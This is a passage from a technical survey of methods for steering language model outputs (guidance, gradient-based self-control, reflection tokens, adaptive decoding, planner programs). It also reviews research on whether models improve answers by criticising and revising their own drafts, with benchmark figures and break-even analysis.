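Guidance can replace the prediction without a prompt with one made under a *negative prompt*, which describes what to avoid. If the invitation to be rude is the negative prompt and γ is 2, each word's weight is its ordinary probability squared, divided by its probability after the invitation. The probabilities of "odd", "silly" and "fair" are then 0.36, 0.12 and 0.52. Guidance suppresses "silly" less than self-debiasing did, but it makes "fair" the most likely word. Because guidance uses ratios, it also cuts the weight of the rare insult to a tenth.

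Sanchez and colleagues found clear gains on tasks where the answer depends on the prompt. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a γ of 1.5 raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On trivia questions, the same setting lowered the LLaMA model's accuracy from 56.0% to 52.7%. Guidance can't supply facts that are missing from the model, and it makes the output less varied. With a γ of 1.1, a small coding model solved 11.8% of problems at the first attempt, up from 11.0% without guidance, but the share it solved within 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 20.1%. At a γ of 2, both figures were well below those of the unguided model.

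For chatbots, the researchers used the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as the prompt. At a γ of 3, human judges thought the guided reply followed the system prompt better 75% of the time. They rated it no worse at answering the user, although relevance declined at a γ of 4 and above. Guidance needs two predictions per token, which nearly doubles the computation, so the researchers compared guided models with unguided ones of twice the size on nine benchmarks. They found no significant difference on five, while guided models did better on two and the larger models did better on two.

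Some methods make a similar comparison using outside data. *Steering Language Generation* (O'Neill, Ting and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a model fine-tuned on real examples from a domain with the same model before fine-tuning, which pushes the output towards that domain. It also uses existing examples as negative prompts so that new text doesn't repeat them. The calculation resembles Sanchez and colleagues', but the examples determine the direction of steering.

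According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), classifier-free guidance is still not widely used when language models generate text. The paper applies the contrast used in classifier-free guidance to reinforcement learning, for both language models and image generators.

### Following the model's own verdict

PPLM shifted a model's hidden states along the gradient of a trained classifier. *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the classifier with a question to the model. Its method, SelfControl, changes the *keys* and *values* that the model stores for each token of the prompt. At every layer, the keys determine how much an earlier token influences the next one, and the values determine what the earlier token contributes.

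The method repeats a short loop:

1. The model reads the prompt and stores its keys and values, which together form H.
2. It writes several answers based on H.
3. After each answer, the software adds a suffix such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" and reads off the probabilities of the two words. The score is the share of "Yes" in their total, as in self-diagnosis.
4. The software keeps the answer with the highest score and computes the gradient of that score with respect to H.
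5. It moves H a step in that direction, trying several step sizes to find one that raises the score. The model then writes new answers from the changed H.

SelfControl keeps the model's weights fixed and uses only the suffix question to guide the text. On prompts that invite toxic text, it lowered Llama-2-7b's average toxicity score from 0.440 to 0.285. Asking for harmless text in the system prompt lowered the score only to 0.415, and raised it on two other models. Simple instructions did better at emotional tone. When the goal was a happier reply, a system prompt improved the score from 4.60 to 1.73 on a scale where lower is better, while SelfControl reached only 3.99. On school mathematics problems, SelfControl raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 26.6% to 37.3%, slightly above the 35.0% it reached when told to reason step by step.

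SelfControl's loop took about 55 seconds, compared with 6 for ordinary generation. To shorten this, Cai and colleagues trained a prefix, a set of adjustable vectors placed in front of the prompt at each layer, to reproduce the changes that SelfControl makes. They ran SelfControl on 100 inputs, which yielded up to 800 examples, and trained the prefix on those with high scores. Generation with the prefix took 5.8 seconds, about as long as without any control. Toxicity on Llama-2-7b was 0.314, slightly higher than with the loop, but the prefix did better than the loop on the other two models. It was nearly useless for mathematics, scoring 27.1%. This may be because a civil tone needs much the same adjustment for every prompt, while each mathematics problem probably needs its own.

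Cai and colleagues tested the gradient's contribution by replacing it with a random vector, while still searching for the step size that gave the best score. Toxicity on Llama-2-7b fell to 0.264, lower than with the gradient. On Mistral-7B the random vector did slightly worse, at 0.296 against 0.282 with the gradient. These gaps are too small to rank the two versions, but they suggest that the gradient wasn't responsible for most of the improvement. Both versions disturb the hidden states to produce different answers, then use the model's verdict to choose among them, and this selection may account for most of the improvement.

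The way SelfControl computes its gradient may explain this. It keeps the answer's text fixed during the calculation, so the gradient shows how to change H to make the model rate its existing answer higher, but that change won't necessarily make the model write a better one. The changed H also affects the next rating, because the model answers the suffix question using the same altered keys and values. Lower Perspective API scores show that the text did become less toxic, but a random change followed by selection could also achieve this.

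The newer *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient a larger role. It inserts adjustable vectors between the prompt and the answer at one of the model's middle layers, so that every later token can draw on them. Its gradient is the direction that would make each token of the finished answer more likely, multiplied by a reward for that answer. It therefore targets what the model writes, while SelfControl's gradient targets the verdict. *GradCuit* also tests a version that moves the vectors in random directions.

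On three models and three sets of mathematics and science questions, ordinary step-by-step reasoning averaged 55.9%, random directions 60.6% and the reward gradient 64.0%. More than half of the gain therefore required no gradient. Some of it came from simply inserting the vectors, since fixed vectors added an average of 1.5 points in a wider test on five models. Random directions also performed about as well as LatentSeek (60.3%), an earlier method that uses a reward gradient but adjusts only the states behind the answer's first tokens. A gradient seems worth computing when it can reach the whole answer, but random variation is a strong baseline that many evaluations leave out.

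As with PPLM, large shifts can produce unnatural text, because such states never occurred in training. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, using a gradient estimated from trial changes. It scales every step to the same length and limits how far the vectors can turn from their original direction.

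### Requesting and grading evidence

Hidden adjustments are hard to inspect, but a model can instead write its controls as tokens. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system supplies passages for the model to use. It adds four kinds of *reflection token* to the model's vocabulary. One indicates whether to search for passages, and the others grade a passage's relevance, how far it supports the model's sentence, and how useful the answer is on a scale from 1 to 5.

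The model decides sentence by sentence. If the probability of the token that requests a search passes a threshold, the retriever fetches several passages, and the model writes a candidate sentence for each. The score of a candidate is

score = p(sentence) + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness

Each grade is the probability of the best token of its kind, divided by the total probability of all tokens of that kind. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. Suppose the customer asks how long the warranty lasts. One candidate has a probability of 0.3 and grades of 0.9 for relevance, 0.2 for support and 0.6 for usefulness. Adding the weighted grades to the probability gives 1.7. Another has a probability of 0.2 and grades of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives 2.15. The second wins because its passage supports it better, although the first had a higher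 probability. Users can change the weights without retraining. Giving support more weight made citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

The model produces these grades itself but learned them from outside labels. GPT-4 graded between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of token, and the researchers trained a critic based on Llama 2 to imitate it. The critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds. The critic then inserted reflection tokens into 150,000 training examples, and the final model learned to write the tokens from those examples. Self-RAG doesn't need GPT-4 or the critic once it is trained, but its standards come from GPT-4, much as SelFee's come from ChatGPT. The retrieved passages are a second outside source of guidance.

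The 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model correctly answered 54.9% of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 48.7% for a model trained on the same questions and answers without reflection tokens and given passages only when answering. In longer answers, 66.9% of Self-RAG's citations supported the claim, compared with 5.0% of the other model's. These results show that a model can learn to check its sentences against evidence, but they give little indication of how well it could have done so without GPT-4's labels.

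### Choosing the amount of randomness

Sampling settings also affect which words a model picks. Sampling with a *temperature* T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a low temperature favours the most likely words. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities of "odd", "silly" and "fair" from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. *Top-p* sampling rules out unlikely words by keeping only the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a limit. Engineers usually use one value of each for a whole task, but an answer may benefit from variety while the model explores a problem and from precision when it states the result.

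Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, let the model set both values at each token. Their system, AutoDeco, adds two small networks that read the model's hidden state. One predicts the temperature, and the other uses that prediction to choose the top-p limit. Nobody can label the ideal temperature for a token, so the researchers trained the networks to make the next word of example solutions more likely, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. An ordinary top-p limit removes words abruptly and so blocks the gradient. During training they replaced it with a gradual one:

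weight = exp(−30 × max(0, C − P))

Here P is the limit, and C is the combined probability of all words down to the current one. Words within the limit keep their full weight, and the weights of the rest fall gradually toward zero.

The training examples were the models' own solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers selected them by rejection sampling, which normally means keeping only solutions that reach the known answer. AutoDeco therefore relies on an outside check during training, but it needs none while writing. Its signal controls only how random the next choice should be and does not assess the quality of the text.

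On four sets of competition problems, AutoDeco raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 42.6% to 46.1%, but it raised the accuracy of the stronger Qwen3-30B only from 56.1% to 56.5%. In every case AutoDeco came within a point of the best fixed settings, which the researchers had found by tuning on the test questions. It added less than 2% to the running time. Training on mathematics also helped with other subjects. The paper reports an average gain of 4.4 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the four scores behind that figure rise by an average of only about 1.6.

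Sometimes the predicted temperature also changed with requests for more or less variety. After extra training, a request for low variety reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61 and changed the temperature on 99 of 100 questions. A request for no randomness still lowered it only modestly, though the right temperature would have been close to zero.

A simpler approach is to set the temperature from the model's uncertainty. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes a 2024 method, EDT, that calculates the temperature from the entropy of the next-word prediction, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) tested whether entropy is enough to choose the temperature well. When a small network chose among four temperatures using the model's full context, the model solved over 80% of problems at the first attempt. When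 the network was given only the entropy, the model solved about 72%, no better than with a fixed setting. High entropy can occur when several phrasings are equally good or when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and these cases call for different temperatures.

### Writing a program to guide the text

The most elaborate controls are plans written as code. In *Self-Steering Language Models* by Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), one model, the Planner, reads the task and writes a Python program. The program directs many copies of a second model, the Follower, which write the text. If the program crashes, the Planner receives the error message and tries again.

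Suppose the task is to write a sentence whose fourth word is "Glasgow". The program lets the Follower choose the first three words, forces the fourth, and multiplies the candidate's score by the probability that the Follower gave to "Glasgow" there. That probability is tiny after "The year begins" and much higher after "She moved to", so the second candidate keeps more of its score. At regular intervals, the software replaces low-scoring candidates with copies of better ones, a technique called sequential Monte Carlo. The program thus guarantees the required word, and the scoring favours sentences in which it sounds natural.

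Grand and colleagues used GPT-4o as the Planner and Llama-3.2-1B as the Follower. On sentences with strict requirements, such as an exact number of characters, the Follower alone succeeded 4% of the time and GPT-4o alone 24%. Together, with 32 candidates per task, they reached 81%, not far below the 95% of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. When the program only checked finished sentences, the rate was 11%, so most of the benefit came from intervening during the writing. But the guided sentences were less coherent. GPT-4o-mini rated their coherence 5.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.0 for the sentences the Follower wrote without guidance, most of which didn't meet the requirements.

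Despite the paper's title, the system is externally guided under the definition used here, because a different, much larger model controls the writer. It required no training on labels, but the researchers wrote example programs by hand for the Planner to learn from, and the Python interpreter does the counting, which is difficult for language models. Grand and colleagues suggest that a single model could play both roles but leave this to future work. That model would have to program well enough to write the plan, which the 1-billion-parameter Follower probably couldn't do.

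## Does a model improve its draft by criticising it?

The controls in the previous section act while the model is still writing. A model can also finish a draft, criticise it and write a new version. This takes only prompts, so users can do it without access to the model's probabilities or hidden states. If the model receives no new information from outside, the process is called *intrinsic self-correction*. Early experiments gave contradictory results, largely because some of them supplied outside information.

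### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its best-known form. One model M does all the work, using separate prompts for drafting, feedback and revision:

1. The model writes a first draft from the task x: y₀ = M(p_draft, x).
2. It reads the task and the current draft and writes feedback: fb_t = M(p_feedback, x, y_t).
3. If the feedback meets the stopping condition, the software returns the current draft.
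4. Otherwise the model writes a new draft from the task and the whole history, y_{t+1} = M(p_revise, x, y₀, fb₀, …, y_t, fb_t), and the loop returns to step 2.

The model stops revising after a fixed number of rounds or when its feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a score it gives its draft. The experiments allowed at most four rounds. Worked examples in the prompts guide the model to give feedback that names the faulty part and proposes a change. In one case, the model had written a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its feedback, it called the loop slow and proposed the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it used in the next draft.

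The gains varied greatly by task:

| Task | What the score measures | ChatGPT, before and after | GPT-4, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Preference | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Preference | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Text using 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered (%) | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
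| Readable code | Well-named variables (%) | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Faster code | Programs optimised (%) | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved (%) | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Each pair of dialogue preference scores adds up to 100 because judges compared the first reply with the refined one and picked a winner. GPT-4's refined replies won about three in four comparisons, which is a clear preference but doesn't mean that 49% more of the replies became acceptable.

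Specific feedback mattered more for some tasks than for others. Without feedback, ChatGPT's score for reversing the sentiment of reviews dropped from 43.2 to 0, while its score for making code faster dropped only from 27.5 to 24.8. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. Averaged over three models, coverage of the given concepts rose from 29.0% to 40.3% in the first round, then to 46.7% and 49.7% in the next two. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, could not carry out the process of criticising and revising its drafts, because it often failed to write feedback in the required format and repeated its draft instead of revising it.

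Mathematics scores barely improved because the model rarely noticed its errors. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good on 94% of the problems. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. The feedback pointed to the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model received good feedback but failed to carry it out in only 6%.

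### Taking away the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined why other researchers had reported large gains in reasoning. Some of the earlier experiments had used the correct answers to stop the revision as soon as the model got the answer right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues tested this procedure with and without using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when the correct answers were used. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the correct answers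 and fell to 74.7% without them. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, possibly because the prompt to look for problems led it to choose other plausible options.

The size of these losses is less certain than their direction. GPT-4's fall of 6.5 points was a difference of 13 problems in a sample of 200, and the researchers sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, so they could vary between runs. GPT-4-Turbo lost 1.5 points after two rounds with one review prompt and 0.5 points with another, while Llama-2-70B fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. But no model finished above its starting accuracy on any of the tests.

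Revision also requires extra calls to the model, and the obvious alternative is to use those calls for *self-consistency*, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. At least five of nine attempts will then be right 73% of the time, and four can be enough if the wrong answers differ. Voting needs no critique, but it lowers accuracy when the model usually makes the same mistake.

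Huang and colleagues used this baseline to test *multi-agent debate*, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and respond to one another's answers. Two rounds of debate used nine responses and solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 76.7% for a single answer and 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent answers.

A weak first prompt can also exaggerate the benefit of revision. In CommonGen-Hard, a concept-coverage task, Madaan and colleagues' first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every concept, so the feedback stage, which checked for missing concepts, supplied part of the task description. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they changed the first prompt to tell the model to include all the concepts, coverage was 81.8% after a single call, and revision, which took seven calls,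 lowered it to 75.1%.

This explains one of Self-Refine's largest gains, but not all of the others. Nobody can fully specify an engaging reply in advance. Madaan and colleagues found that human judges preferred ChatGPT's refined outputs to every one of four independent samples. Huang and colleagues accept that revision may improve style or safety, where a model can often tell whether a response is suitable.

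### The break-even condition

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The repairs add (1 − a)f to the accuracy and the damage removes ah, so

new accuracy = a + (1 − a)f − ah

Revision therefore helps only if

(1 − a)f > ah, or f / h > a / (1 − a)

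A model with 50% accuracy improves if it repairs wrong answers at a higher rate than it damages right ones. At 80% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than four times the damage rate, and at GPT-4's 95.5%, about 21 times (0.955 / 0.045 = 21.2). If GPT-4 spoiled 1% of its right answers, it would need to repair over 21% of its wrong ones to improve. If it spoiled 5%, it would lose 4.8 points, more than the 4.5 it could gain by repairing every error. Stopping at the correct answer sets the damage rate h to zero, so any repair counts as a gain.

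Solving the condition for a shows that revision helps as long as the initial accuracy is below f / (f + h), which makes it easy to compare experiments. The two rates aren't constant, though. As a model improves, its remaining errors are likely to be harder to repair, so f may fall just as the condition becomes stricter.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used the same accounting to test 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether correlations imply a cause (Corr2Cause). A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Many answers changed in each direction, which the average effect doesn't show. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers and made 159 correct ones wrong.

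Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%. It repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. At those rates, revision breaks even at an initial accuracy of 65%. But 17.4% is very low for this model. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured an initial accuracy of 81.8% for the same model on the same benchmark, and their revision prompt lowered it to 67.2%. At Zhang's repair and damage rates, revision would lower that initial accuracy by about 9 points. The first answers in Zhang's run were probably poor for reasons that had little to do with the model's ability, like the first drafts in CommonGen-Hard.

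### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed revision could mean that the model didn't find the mistake or that it couldn't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. The mistakes were clear enough that human annotators agreed almost perfectly. They then asked five models to name the exact step where the first mistake occurred or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but was right in only 52.9% of cases.

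To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, the researchers told it where the first one was. The software kept the steps before it, sampled a different version of the faulty step, and let the model continue from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Backtracking from a random step repaired only 5% to 22%. The model could often produce a better step, though it didn't need to understand its mistake because the software had already ruled out the bad one.

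Revision can spoil a right answer even when the model is given the exact location of the mistake, because a chain of reasoning can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. On the object-tracking task, the method repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but a model with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is about 87%, though this figure is rough because the 6.7% comes from only 3 of 45 examples.

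Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that models can detect many of these errors but don't treat their own reasoning as something to challenge. In a typical test, the model's reasoning contains a wrong claim such as 5 × 16 = 96, followed by an instruction to check for errors. In other versions, the software also repeats the claim as a user message, a tool output or a stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 86.7% of cases when it also appeared as a memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3% when the claim also appeared as a user message. The most effective presentation significantly increased the rejection rate in 10 of 12 settings, by between 23 and 93 percentage points, with 30 examples in each.

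The role label probably explains only part of the effect. The repeated copy contains only the wrong claim, so it also shows where the error is, and that information helped in Tyen and colleagues' experiment. A follow-up on one model found that marking off the claim raised the correction rate and that adding the role label raised it further. The change didn't make final answers more accurate, because the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. A test that counts only explicit corrections therefore underestimates how often a model detects an error. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B already rejected 76.7% of the claims in its own reasoning, and no label significantly raised that rate.

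Small models seem to have trouble improving their answers even with much more help. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were given the correct answer to each question they had got wrong, wrote themselves a hint that didn't reveal it, and tried again. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, even though it could not fall because the models retried only the questions they had got wrong. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, as they tended to fill up with repetition and invented material.

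In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B to revise its text over five rounds. Repeated instructions to avoid toxic language lowered the average toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.043, while feedback from a separate DeepSeek model lowered it to 0.022. On questions about age stereotypes from the BBQ benchmark, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with instructions alone and to 98.8% with outside feedback. When the model also reasoned step by step, it reached 99.3% without the feedback. The right answer to all of these questions was "unknown", so a model that only became more reluctant to answer would also have improved.

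Liu and colleagues then gave the model two of its own responses from different rounds and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. A model can evidently write less toxic text on request without reliably recognising which version is less toxic. The instruction may account for much of the improvement that people attribute to self-criticism.

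### Training a model to revise

Prompting relies on whatever ability to revise a model already has. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train that ability. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the MATH problems on its first attempt and 41.4% after it was prompted to look for errors. Fine-tuning the model on examples of successful corrections caused two difficulties.

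Training a model on examples of corrections has two problems. The first is that the examples contain the original model's mistakes. Training changes which mistakes the model makes, and its skill at correcting the old ones doesn't carry over to the new ones. The second is that the model can do well in training by writing the best first answer it can and then leaving it alone. In one version, which included examples of right answers that stayed right, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts and never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

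Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's current answers and has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. This stops it from putting all its effort into the first answer. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

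bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α at 2, the reward for the second attempt is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The reward therefore penalises the same right-to-wrong changes that are counted in the break-even condition.

After training, the model solved 60.0% of problems at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second, a gain of 4.4 points where it had previously lost 11.2. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which revision corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts was 2.2 points, and without the bonus it was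 2.6.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% at the first attempt. SCoRe's second attempt was 2.6 points better, but it took twice as many answers. Kumar and colleagues also ran the test that Huang and colleagues had called for, in which both methods generate the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Trained revision therefore improved accuracy more than sampling alone, at least for these models and problems.

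On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, the trained model improved from 52.4% to 64.6% by revising its drafts without seeing any test results. The untrained model improved from 53.7% to 56.7%. SCoRe is self-guided when in use, but every reward during training came from an answer checker or a set of program tests.

Feng and colleagues trained models to revise biased reasoning, and their results follow a similar pattern. Their method, Self-Debias, differs from the self-debiasing of Schick and colleagues. Training starts with 20,000 annotated examples, many of which pair a biased chain of reasoning with a verified unbiased one. The model learns both to give the unbiased answer directly and to reach it by revising the biased reasoning. Later it also trains on its own revisions if they settle on the same conclusion over several rounds.

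Across eight tests of fairness and general ability, prompted self-correction lowered the average scores of four ordinary models by 6.5 to 13.5 points, with the largest drop in Qwen3-8B, from 77.5 to 64.0. After training, a second pass raised the average by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The trained models already averaged between 80.6 and 81.7 on their first answers, so most of the benefit of training appeared before any revision. The second pass helped more in mathematics, where it raised scores by 1.9 to 2.7 points.

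Feng and colleagues also forced ordinary models to begin with a biased step. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the models then wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", which can signal that a model has detected a problem, yet they usually still ended with the biased conclusion.

### Which answers are worth revising?

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found much better results on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the SAT (Boolean satisfiability) task, the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires reading through the formula. Revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku and from 97% to 100% for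 Gemini. For every model, revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

Revision did more damage on harder reasoning questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where it spoiled up to 13.3% of all answers. Within the reasoning benchmark, revision tended to help more when answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65) and when the task took more reasoning (0.54). Two language models rated the tasks on both properties, so the ratings are approximate. In the word game Codenames, which has no single right answer, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

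Revision significantly improved scores on every benchmark when the researchers pooled the five models' results. This differs from Huang and colleagues' findings, but the revised answers used extra computation and the experiment did not compare them with a majority vote. On SAT, the models probably did check their answers, because they changed so few correct answers to wrong ones. The gains on the other benchmarks are harder to interpret.

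The table applies the break-even condition to these and earlier results. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the counts or shares each paper reports.

| Model and test | Source | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | Stav and colleagues | 35% | 50% | 6% | 89% | +30.3 |
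| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | Stav and colleagues | 34% | 16% | 27% | 37% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | Zhang | 80% | 48% | 4% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | Kumar and colleagues | 53% | 10% | 30% | 24% | −11.2 |
| Same model after SCoRe | Kumar and colleagues | 60% | 15% | 2% | 86% | +4.4 |

Gemini's small gain on Humanity's Last Exam is misleading. When revising, the model was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer. Accuracy rose only because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong.

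If revision helps some answers and harms others, a system could try to revise only those it would help. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a second pass would help, using features such as the model's confidence and whether the answer had the right format. On BoolQ, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier selected no useful revisions, so accuracy with selection stayed at 56.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, revising everything added more than 25 points, and selection added another 0.6.

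These classifiers learned from correct answers, so they reintroduce an outside signal. Zhang also treats the results as exploratory, because the surviving records can't be used to confirm that every evaluation used data separate from the training data. The wording of the prompt also matters. Zhang compared five revision instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, and stronger encouragement to switch answers ruined more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

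### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought before they answer, and these often contain phrases like "Wait, let me check". The models learn this habit in training and do it without being prompted to revise. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, all from 2025, and used another model to find every place where a solution stated a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such place as reflection.

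More than 90% of the reflections confirmed a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, but the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first ones. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, while an efficient checker would do the opposite. Cutting reflection short reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%.

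Reflection was still useful as training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth statement of the answer, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained on the longer solutions were 4.05 points more accurate on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suspect that repeated checks show a model several ways of solving the same problem.

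Their method misses corrections that a model makes before it states any answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also looked for these. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO, collected over a million chains of thought, and used GPT-4o to mark those in which the model switched approaches. Such shifts occurred in 6.3% of the chains and did not become more helpful as training went on. On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 28% of the time when it switched approaches and 66% when it didn't.

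Part of that gap arises because models change approach more often on hard problems. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the smaller Qwen model's gap on mathematics shrank from 11.8 points to about 6. Even the remaining gap doesn't prove that changing approach caused the failures, since a model may change approach because its attempt is already going badly.

Asking the same small model to reconsider its answers worked better, raising its accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and replaced 23,500 right answers with wrong ones. These were about 23% of its wrong answers and about 23% of its right ones, so if those rates held, the same request would stop helping at an accuracy of roughly 51%. On crossword clues, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

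Averages can also hide large effects on individual problems. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) forced a model through several rounds by adding the word "Wait" and then asking for a new answer. On some problems, the success rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while on others it fell or stayed the same. The model could use the added text to reason further as well as to check its answer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The results suggest that reflection shifts probability from one answer to another, which may be better or worse.

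All of these problems have answers that a program can check. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) instead used an open-ended task in which eight models had to find or write test questions without copying existing ones. Reflection raised the pass rate by about 22 points, with a larger gain when the models had to find questions than when they had to write them. But the models repeated their original type of failure more often than chance would predict, and reasoning models did no better than the others. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly restated the rule against copying while choosing a question that broke it.

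## How does a model train on its own judgments?

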